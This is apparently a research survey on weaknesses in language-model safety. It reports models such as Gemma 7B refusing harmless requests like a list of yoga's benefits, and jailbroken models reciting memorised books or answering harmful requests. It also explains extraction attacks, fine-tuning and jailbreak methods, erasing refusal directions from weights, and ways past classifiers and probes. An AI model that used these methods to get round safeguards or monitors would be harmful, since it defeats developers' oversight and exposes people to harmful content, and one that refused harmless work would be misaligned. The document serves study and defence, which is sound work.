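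A follow-up test shows why the standard method had missed so much. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had recited, gave each one back to it without the last 50 tokens, and let it continue. It produced the correct ending in 3.5% of cases, although it had written every one of those endings before. The Instruct model produced 75% of them. So a chat model can fail to complete a passage that it has certainly memorised. (The 75% is not an estimate of how much either model memorised overall, because the test used only passages that ChatGPT had already recited.)

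OpenAI probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, yet both had memorised the same passages. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the text came from pretraining and that the far shorter training that followed erased little of it.

There is only a speculative explanation for why a model that abandons its task emits training text. In pretraining, developers join many documents end to end with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore whatever came before the marker. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, long repetition pushed some activations close to those that the start-of-text marker produces. If the same happens in ChatGPT, the model would in effect forget the conversation and begin a new document. However, LLaMA 7B did not emit training text in this test, so the explanation is incomplete.

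### What the patch left in place

OpenAI heard about the attack in August 2023, and it no longer works. The researchers' blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes an exploit from the vulnerability behind it. A developer can stop the exploit by training the model to refuse endless repetition or by filtering out prompts that ask for it. But the model still contains the memorised text and can still depart from its chat behaviour for other reasons.

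Nasr and colleagues showed with a second attack that safety training had hidden memorised text rather than removed it. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make ChatGPT continue text as a pretrained model does. It then emitted training text over 900 times as often as in the standard test, and more than 23% of attempts produced some. They could also reconstruct particular news articles and books. They think this attack is harder to prevent without major changes to the fine-tuning service, because customers use the service to change how the model responds.

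The blog post also notes that a hundred million people were using ChatGPT every week, yet nobody seemed to have noticed how readily it could leak training data. The best available tests would have missed this too. The researchers therefore want developers to test the pretrained model as well as the finished product. Outsiders usually can't test the pretrained model because companies seldom release it.

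### Whole books from commercial models

The longest passage extracted from ChatGPT was just over 4,000 characters, about two printed pages. Two years later, Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a novel. They gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more without supplying any further text. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order.

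Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, at first refused to reproduce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A simple automated jailbreak succeeded on the 258th attempt, and the model then wrote out 95.8% of the novel. It also reproduced at least 94% of *1984* and of two out-of-copyright books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. A jailbreak does not change a model's weights, so the text of *Harry Potter* must already have been in them when the model refused.

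Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced text from the book without a jailbreak, so it was not well hidden in either model. One almost unbroken stretch of Gemini's output matched 9,070 words of the book. The continuation requests cost $2.44 for Gemini and about $120 for Claude.

Most of the runs on thirteen books produced 10% of the book or less. GPT-4.1 reproduced none of the text of *A Game of Thrones*, but wrote scenes with the right characters and events in different words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and no model could continue it.

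GPT-4.1's low score for *Harry Potter*, about 3,200 words, partly reflects the model's refusal to continue after the first chapter, not only how much it had memorised. When the researchers restarted the procedure at each chapter of the books they were testing and retried after refusals, they found memorised text that the first method had missed.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their method in September 2025. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product. The method still worked on some of the systems on 9 December.

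### Training on one author, reciting another

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues looked for hidden text by fine-tuning models instead of jailbreaking them. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has published weights. They trained the models to turn a detailed plot summary into a passage in an author's style, a task that a company selling writing software might choose.

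In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models only on passages from books by Haruki Murakami. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 51 books by 32 other authors and collected 100 answers for each passage. They tested another 30 books after fine-tuning the models on other works by each book's author.

They measured the share of a book's words that fell within a run of at least five matching words in any of the answers, leaving out phrases that were already in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 7.4% of the average book and never copied more than 26 words in a row. It didn't refuse the task. It wrote new passages that described the same events in different words. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models covered 48.5% of the average book by another author. A few examples for GPT-4o show how widely the results varied:

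| Book | Covered before | Longest run before | Covered after | Longest run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 11 words | 91.9% | 394 words |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 18 words | 72.3% | 425 words |
| *Beach Read* | 7.2% | 13 words | 38.0% | 17 words |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 13 words | 25.4% | 15 words |

Coverage alone can mislead because short matches also occur by chance. The fine-tuned model covered 38% of *Beach Read* without ever reproducing more than 17 words in a row. Across the books by other authors, 76.6% of the covered words lay in runs of only five to nine words. Liu and colleagues estimated chance coverage by comparing books with the fine-tuned models' answers about unrelated books, and found it was 11.1%. The original GPT-4o's 7.4% is therefore not evidence of a leak. Chance coverage may be higher than 11.1% when a model is writing about the right characters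 and events, which this comparison did not test.

The long runs are much better evidence. A run of 425 words is about 560 tokens. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 0.5, its chance of producing the whole run would be less than one in 10^168, so 100 attempts per passage can't explain it. Runs of more than 50 words made up 5.6% of the covered text, or roughly 3% of the average book by another author, but they covered 69% of *Coraline*. The reported coverage of 85% to 90% therefore applies to a few heavily memorised books, not the typical one.

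### What the controls rule out

The fine-tuned models did not get the text from their new training data, because Murakami's novels contain no long passages of Margaret Atwood's. Liu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of authors and got very similar results, so the effect was not specific to Murakami.

The summaries are a more plausible explanation for the copying, because each was about half as long as the passage it described and kept the characters' names and the order of events. But before fine-tuning, GPT-4o received the same kind of summary and copied almost nothing. Among the fine-tuned models, summaries that shared more with the original passage did not lead to noticeably longer copied runs. All the correlations were within 0.09 of zero, over 73,170 combinations of passage and model.

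Alternatively, practice at the task may have been enough, whatever the training text. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, and separately on machine-written stories, then tested both versions on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while the machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs.

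This result also counts against the idea that fine-tuning merely removes a habit of refusing, since fine-tuning on machine-written stories should then have worked too. Liu and colleagues think the models had seen Woolf's novels in pretraining, and that training on familiar text reactivates other text from the same period. However, machine-written stories also differ from literary novels in style, and this comparison used only one test book. Fine-tuning on novels that people wrote after the models' pretraining would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of style.

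The most direct comparison uses Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published versions from before and after instruction training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The pretrained version covered up to 92.0% of a book and reproduced as many as 2,680 words in a row. In the instruction-trained version, coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, close to the level that accidental matches can produce. After fine-tuning on Murakami, coverage rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The pattern was the same for two French novels, even though the fine-tuning was entirely in English.

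Training on a different author could not have restored these books if instruction training had erased them, so most of the text must have stayed in the weights. The part that did not return may be gone, or a better method might extract it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because instruction training changes much else about how a model writes. GPT-4o's original answers suggest that a model can stop reproducing memorised text because it has learned to write in an assistant's style, even if it hasn't learned to withhold anything.

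The commercial models in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and no comparable results for the leading models of late 2026 appear to be public. Newer products may have better filters, but a filter changes only what users receive, not what the model has memorised. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a filter that sometimes returned an empty reply when an answer matched a known book, and this lowered some of its scores in the fine-tuning experiments.

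### Uncertainty before recitation

Fine-tuning and jailbreaks show that the text is there, but not what sets off a recital that nobody asked for. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, gave Llama 2 70B 500 repetitive tasks, which it abandoned 78% of the time, and measured how uncertain it was about each next token. They used entropy,

H = −Σ *p*(*v*) × log₂ *p*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the probability the model gives to token *v* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If it spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 tokens, the entropy is 10 bits.

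When the model abandoned its task and recited training text, it first went through a long stretch of high entropy, meaning it was uncertain about the next token. When it produced only nonsense, the rise in entropy beforehand was usually smaller or shorter. Ko and colleagues consider this uncertainty necessary for recitation but not sufficient, because recitation often did not follow it.

Prompts designed to keep a model uncertain extracted training text from Llama 2 70B at a rate of up to 22.2%. For safety-trained models, the attack also included further training that weakened the chat behaviour. Its rate reached 18.8% on Llama 3 70B, compared with 2.8% for an earlier fine-tuning attack that also had no access to the training data. This suggests that uncertainty helps cause models to recite training text and doesn't just precede it, although the extra training may account for part of the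 effect in the safety-trained models.

The result fits the idea that a model reverts to pretraining text when the conversation gives it little information about what should come next. That explanation probably doesn't apply to a request for a famous novel, since a model that has memorised the book assigns a high probability to each next token.

### Text that later training adds

Models can also memorise new text during training after pretraining. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied the examples developers use to teach instruction-following, safety, mathematics and other skills. Companies often keep these examples secret because they are expensive to make and give a model much of its advantage.

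The researchers worked with OLMo 2, whose developer publishes its training data. They prompted it with only the formatting that opens a user's message, which developers normally introduce after pretraining. The model then wrote examples, many of which closely resembled the ones it had trained on.

The number of outputs that counted as copies depended on the measure. In one case the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed most of the wrong answers. A standard character comparison gave the two versions a similarity of 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, while another AI model's comparison of their meaning gave 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching characters misses at least nine-tenths of the extractable data. Their own measure is looser, and it could count two exercises built on the same pattern as copies even if the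 model had learned only the pattern. Such exercises would not harm privacy, but they would still be useful to a competitor. Barbero and colleagues also trained a smaller model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It did roughly as well on most tests as one trained on the original set, though it was worse at following precise instructions.

Researchers also found copies of data from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers rather than for imitating text. The model Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced some of its training questions word for word. During this training, the probability the model assigned to some questions rose from about 10^−11 to 10^−5, and the researchers don't know why. They tested only open models, because users of closed products can't normally control how the prompt is formatted.

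### Unlearning

If ordinary safety training leaves memorised text in place, developers can try to remove it with unlearning methods, which train a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain material. But as with safety training, a model that stops reproducing the material may still contain it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this in much the same way as the Murakami experiment. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and asked about others that couldn't be inferred from the first group. For facts learned in pretraining, this restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so the methods had mostly suppressed the information rather than removing it. The test used short facts, not long passages, so it doesn't show how well the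 same methods would work on a novel.

A developer who wants to be sure the memorised text is gone can retrain the model without it. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and it works only if the developer also finds every quotation and near-copy in the rest of the corpus.

### The legal dispute over stored copies

In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models are large sets of numbers and keep no copies of what they learn from, as Liu and colleagues report. Google made a similar statement. But a model can store *Coraline* without containing a readable file of it, just as a compressed file isn't readable until a program unpacks it. Experiments have now recovered most of several books from models, so the claim that the model learned only general patterns is wrong for those books. Many other books yielded little or nothing, and the experiments don't show whether the models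 learned only general patterns from them.

Courts have disagreed about whether text stored in this form is legally a copy. Liu and colleagues recount that in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London found no infringement by the image generator Stable Diffusion because the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German court found that both the text a model recites and the text memorised inside it can infringe copyright. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that this ruling was under appeal.

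Whether a model still contains memorised text after safety training affects where authors can sue. If a company trains a model in the United States, a British court can't normally hear a claim about copying that took place there. Liu and colleagues argue that if the model itself contains copies, offering it in Britain could bring the case under British law.

US courts have focused on training and on what models output. In 2025, the judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* held that training on books can be fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. In neither case had the authors shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Liu and colleagues think that evidence of extraction could change such decisions. In an earlier case about Google's scanned library, the court gave weight to how well Google protected the scans, and they compare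 a model's safeguards to that protection.

The fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence that models store books than that people could use them instead of buying books. The researchers made each summary from the passage they wanted the model to reproduce, so anyone repeating the method would already need the book. The Gemini 2.5 Pro result is more awkward for the companies because the model reproduced three-quarters of a novel from little more than the opening words, at a cost of $2.44.

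## Whether reading a model's internals helps to stop jailbreaks

Researchers can't look up a memorised novel in a model's weights, so they had to extract it to prove it was there. They have had more success studying refusals, by recording a model's activations while it processes requests and comparing the requests it refuses with the ones it answers. These comparisons test Amodei's argument that developers who can see inside a model should be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

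### Directions in the activations

A language model is a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts seem to have their own direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept seems to be present.

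To find a direction for refusal, researchers average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones. Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, and the averages were (4, 5) and (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the arrow of length 1 is *r* = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activations *x* = (3, 6) lies 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6 along it. Researchers can erase the direction by subtracting that part,

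*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*,

which leaves (−0.96, 0.72), a point with nothing along the arrow. They can also add the arrow to the activations of a harmless request. Erasing tests whether the model needs the direction in order to refuse, and adding tests whether the direction is enough to cause a refusal.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tried both erasing and adding a direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In every model they found one direction that passed both tests. When they added it to Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated the erasing on four models with 200 plainly harmful requests. The share of requests that got a harmful answer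 rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%.

Erasing the direction changed little else. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% on a broad test of knowledge before the change and 79.8% after. This fits the view that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place and adds refusal on top of it. In these models, one subtraction was enough to remove the refusal. According to Arditi and colleagues, anyone who has the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model can make the change permanent for less than $5 of computing.

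They also found that a string of nonsense, which a program had optimised to defeat refusals, reduced the activations of harmful requests along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless ones. Random strings of the same length did not. The eight components that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful words in the request, but when the nonsense was attached, they drew on that instead. This is a mechanical explanation of why a meaningless string can work, but it comes from testing a single string on a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

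### More than one way to refuse

Later work has kept the finding, but not the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reports that in 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions, any of which can control refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusing to help with crime, declining a task the model can't do, and asking for missing details. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions are related but distinct.

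Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and when a direction was added at full strength, it usually refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals, which ranged from a lecture on the law to a brief expression of confusion.

Erasing directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma 2, erasing a direction drawn from one kind of refusal stopped at most 14% of the refusals in a mixed set, while erasing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds stopped 81%. So the one powerful direction is partly a product of averaging over varied requests. Joad and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that refusals have a core of shared features and many others specific to particular topics and styles.

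### Registering harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues noted that their direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, including the markers that a chat product adds after the request.

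When the model mistakenly answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they resembled those for requests the model accepts. The activations at the first position therefore reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the second reflect what the model is about to do. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

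Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the harm and refusal directions do different things. They asked a model whether a harmless request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader on LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may indeed be shallow, meaning that it produces words of refusal without any decision to decline.

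For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the harm signal stayed high. But *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that in most of the models it tested, successful jailbreaks also lowered the harm signal. The types of jailbreak that lowered it most were not the ones that worked most often, though, so a weaker harm signal can't fully explain why jailbreaks work.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that it depends on the attack. They measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B for successful jailbreaks of three types, before the model began its answer and while it was writing:

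| How the attack disguises the request | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | High | Suppressed | High |
| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | High | High |
| Hiding it in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

In the first two cases, the activations show that the answer is harmful while the model is producing it. Chua and colleagues think this signal comes too late to change an answer already under way. In the second row, the refusal signal was high before the model answered, but it answered anyway, so something other than this one direction must also affect whether the model refuses.

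HARC, another repair based on these measurements, fine-tunes a model so that the two signals rise together on harmful requests, both before and during the answer. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Needless refusals, which most safety training increases, also fell on a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, from 10.9% to 3.5% for Llama.

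The repair helped least where the activations contained the least useful information. Attacks that hide the request in code still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama, down from 35%. Someone with the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers, who got past most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined.

### One jailbreak traced step by step

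Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces a single jailbreak token by token in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, showing how it unfolds in a way that averages over hundreds of requests can't. The prompt asked how to make a weapon but disguised the weapon's name, so the model had to assemble the word from pieces. Different parts of the network supplied different pieces, which came together only in the output, so nothing inside the model represented the whole word until the model had written it.

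By then the model had started to comply. Features associated with harmful requests became active, but others that promote correct grammar and consistency with the preceding text led it to finish the sentence. It gave a sentence of instructions and began to refuse in the next one.

A model trained on next-token prediction would be expected to push to finish a sentence, since sentences in its training text seldom break off halfway. In that respect, the trace supports the statistical account. It also supports the criticism of safety training, because the model had learned to refuse but could do so much more easily at the start of a sentence than in the middle. This resembles the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues measured. A filter that checked only the prompt would have had to decode the disguised request, but one that read the answer could have stopped it when it named the weapon.

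Of the possible causes of the jailbreak, our poor understanding of the model's internals has the least support. The model would have finished its sentence in the same way even if everyone had understood its weights. Our poor understanding better explains why nobody predicted the weakness. Tracing helped less with prediction than Amodei hopes, because the researchers already had the jailbreak when they began. The method also gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

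### Small changes that keep the meaning

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, May 2026) presents a theory about whether such weaknesses can be avoided. The theory starts from the fact that a model first turns each token into a list of numbers. An attacker has to swap whole words, but a mathematician can study the effect of changing those numbers slightly.

Some small changes alter how harmful the request is to the model, and it ought to respond to those. A refusal-escape direction is a change that leaves the harmful meaning alone and still shifts the model from refusing towards answering. Chen and colleagues define it as

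*R* = *P*(*J*ᵀ*Y*).

Here *Y* is the direction in the model's final activations that leads from refusing to answering, and *J* describes how small changes to the input move those activations. *J*ᵀ*Y* is the input change that moves the model fastest towards answering. *P* removes the part of that change that would alter the input's harmful meaning, and *R* is what remains.

Suppose an input had only two numbers, the first for how harmful the request is and the second for its phrasing, and the change that most quickly made the model more willing to answer was (−3, 0.5). The −3 makes the request less harmful, which should make a model more willing to answer. Setting it to zero leaves *R* = (0, 0.5). Changing only the phrasing therefore still makes the model slightly more willing to answer, and an attacker can combine many such changes. If *R* were zero for every harmful input, small changes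 of phrasing would not have this effect.

The definition assumes that the model interprets a harmful request as the attacker intends, and that for small changes to the request, this interpretation depends only on a limited set of directions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in real models the interpretation may depend on the input in more complicated ways.

The main theorem also requires the network's calculations to be analytic, a strong form of smoothness. If two analytic functions agree on a small patch, they agree on the whole connected region around it, just as two parabolas that coincide along a short stretch coincide everywhere. To remove every refusal-escape direction near harmful requests, the main layers of the network must follow a particular formula there. Because they are analytic, they must then follow the same formula near harmless requests. If being helpful requires a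 different formula, no setting of the weights can both remove those directions and keep the model helpful.

That "if" makes the trade-off between safety and usefulness conditional. Chen and colleagues consider the conflict likely but do not prove that it arises in every real model. They add that a developer may not need to remove these directions completely, which weakens the theorem a good deal. An analytic function can be almost zero in one place and quite different in another. The logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−*x*), for example, is about 0.00005 at *x* = −10 and almost exactly 1 at *x* = 10. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude a model that is almost perfectly resistant and still helpful.

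The experiments used five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and five known attacks. Adding empty placeholder tokens to a harmful request exposed a refusal-escape direction where there had been none. The researchers had defined harmful meaning so that this direction was zero for the original request, which makes the contrast less impressive. They also gradually changed each harmful prompt into a successful jailbreak, and the refusal-escape direction accounted for nearly all of the shift towards answering. They did not measure this for failed jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the direction distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones.

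The theory makes the statistical account more precise. Under this theory, how likely a model is to answer depends on many features of the prompt, just as a linear classifier's score depends on every pixel in an image. Safety training would have to cancel the effect of every feature unrelated to harm.

### Refusals with a backup

If jailbreaks work by suppressing one refusal signal, a developer could give the model several. Coalson and Hong argue that ordinary refusals are "fail-open", like a lock that releases in a power cut, rather than "fail-closed", like one that stays shut. Models contain several refusal directions, but suppressing the strongest is often enough to get an answer, and all six attacks in their study weakened it.

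Their remedy, published in February 2026, is to train the model in rounds. In the first round, they find a direction that the model needs in order to refuse, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. In the second, they find the direction the model now relies on, block both directions, and train again. After up to ten rounds, the model should be able to refuse in several independent ways. Harmless prompts in the training data keep it from learning to refuse everything.

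Averaged over five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense text optimised by a program | 44.2% | 1.7% |
| Cover stories evolved by a program | 38.5% | 0.4% |
| Rewording by another model | 23.9% | 2.3% |
| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 20.2% | 0.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Scrambled word order | 39.4% | 5.0% |

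The overall average attack success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. For the first three attacks, the researchers searched for new prompts against each hardened model instead of reusing old ones, a stricter test than most. Most of the remaining weakness was to scrambled word order on Gemma 2 9B, where the attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time.

An older method called LAT, which trains a model while disturbing its activations, reached 2.1%, and the difference between the two is not statistically significant. But Coalson and Hong's models were more useful, complying with 88.5% of harmless requests on average, compared with 77.6% for LAT.

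Erasure tests give direct evidence that the backups work. In the hardened Llama 3 8B, erasing all ten directions found during training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a version trained without blocking the earlier directions, erasing all ten raised the rate to 97%. No attack suppressed all the active directions at once.

However, five of the ten directions in the hardened model were hardly active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that in later rounds the model learned to refuse through mechanisms that aren't directions, so their tools can't find them. Using the model's internals to make it more secure may therefore have made those internals harder to read.

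Even with this defence, Llama 3 8B gives harmful answers at least 83.5% of the time if the attacker can supply the first words of the answer. When attackers tried 7,200 random variations of each request, they succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 12% to Gemma 2 2B with the defence, compared with 98% and 82% without it. Coalson and Hong did not test models that reason at length before answering, and nobody has published a comparable test on a leading commercial model.

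### Detectors that read activations

Blocking an answer can be easier than getting the model to refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tried both on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, under an attack that suppressed its refusals, using the same harm signal, a direction in the model's activations. At the best settings, adding this direction to the activations restored refusals for 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones. A monitor that only read the signal caught every harmful request and raised no false alarms. These figures come from one small model and one attack, but the contrast makes sense because adding the direction affects every request, while a monitor can leave harmless ones alone.

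Such a monitor can also catch requests that a separate filter misses. Zhao and colleagues built one from the harm signal in Qwen2 and tested it on jailbreaks that use persuasion. It identified 75% of them, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify harmful text, identified 17.8%. The harm signal also remained largely unchanged after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

Detectors of this kind add little computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Llama 3 8B performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token it processes. A detector that takes a weighted sum of 4,096 activations adds 4,096 more, or about one for every two million.

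By 2026 the largest companies, including OpenAI, were using probes, which read a model's internal activations, in their products. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that combines probes with separate classifier models. A first check that needs little computing screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second that needs much more. If the first check uses 0.1 units of computing per exchange, the second uses 100, and 2% of exchanges reach the second, the average is 0.1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.1 units instead of 100. Anthropic reports that its system needs a fortieth of the computing of the single classifier it used for comparison, and that it refuses 0.05% of production traffic. The saving reduces security, because attacks that the first check misses never reach the second.

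Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reports that detectors that worked on short inputs often failed on long ones. For example, if a detector gives a score of 1 to 50 tokens about breaking into a computer and 0 to every other token in a 100,000-token document, the average score is only 0.0005, which is easy to overlook, although the highest score is still 1. Google's researchers developed detectors that handle long inputs better, but found that these detectors also needed varied training examples to handle long conversations and jailbreaks. Pairing a detector with a language model that checks the doubtful cases gave the best accuracy with little computation. Google has since put such detectors into public versions of Gemini.

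Attackers can target these detectors too, and knowledge of a model's internals serves them as well as it serves defenders.

Amodei's prediction has therefore come partly true. Companies can now read activations to build detectors that need little compute, and the same approach has led to training that makes smaller models more resistant to known attacks. But it has not produced a list of the prompts that would get past a model, or a way to certify that there are none. Researchers build these detectors from examples of harm they already have, and the detectors can pick up only what shows up in the activations. In Chua and colleagues' tests, requests hidden in computer code looked much like harmless ones until the model began to answer. A low detector score can mean either that a request is harmless or that its disguise has worked on both the model and the detector.

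## How far engineering has raised the cost of a jailbreak

By the filtering theorem, some disguise will get past any filter much weaker than the model, and adaptive attackers have broken most published defences. Neither result shows how much work an attack takes. Since 2025, companies have spent heavily on making jailbreaks harder, especially for requests about weapons and hacking. Jailbreaking the best-defended products used to take minutes and now takes many hours, but a reusable jailbreak for at least one other leading model still cost about $58 in July 2026.

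### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's main addition was a pair of classifiers around the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote example requests and answers for every category. The researchers then used programs to translate and reword the examples and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the content in many forms. To cover a new threat, a developer edits the list and generates new examples.

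One classifier checks the request. The other scores the answer after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold, even partway through, where the refusals that Qi and colleagues measured were weakest.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total (range 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. Nine contained answers to more than six. Some of those nine might have counted as universal jailbreaks under a threshold that other testers use, which is three-quarters of the questions.

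This early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to block chemical weapons content. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unprotected model and used 23.7% more compute. Against automated jailbreaks, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. But it was tested only against automated attacks, not by the contestants, who had spent their thousands of hours on the early version.

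In a smaller comparison, safety training provided little of the protection. The researchers replayed a sample of the contestants' prompts against several set-ups. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training, 14% for the safety-trained model, and 0.5% once both classifiers were running. The first figure is low because contestants often changed a question so much that the answer was no longer harmful. Larger classifiers and more training examples generally improved security.

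### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that further attacks exposed. Attackers got past the first classifier by scattering pieces of a harmful request through innocent material, and past the second by having the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the request. Glukhov and colleagues had already described this limit on filters that read only the answer. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together.

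That classifier was more expensive, so the researchers added a quick first check, and in the final version they used an activation detector for it. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it answered more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
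|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| With a quick first check | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with an activation detector | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and hard to doubt. The gain in robustness is less certain, because serious jailbreaks were rare in every test. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final version and found one serious jailbreak. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The three newer systems together give stronger evidence of a gain, with 8 serious jailbreaks in about a million attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation.

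The fall in refusals may also be smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the final version to answer all eight questions. No participant found one for the previous version either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools. A finding of no universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who searched for one.

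### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has the longest record of outside testing. Davies, whose team at the institute does this work, measures progress by how long the team needs to find a universal jailbreak. For one model, it needed about ten minutes and used an attack that was already public. For another, released six months later, it needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. At the time of his talk, the team had still broken every model it had tried.

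The time the institute's team needed to jailbreak a model varied so widely that an average is not very informative. On one model, the team needed about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. A company's impressive test results for a model can therefore be accurate even if somebody posts a real screenshot of it saying something vile.

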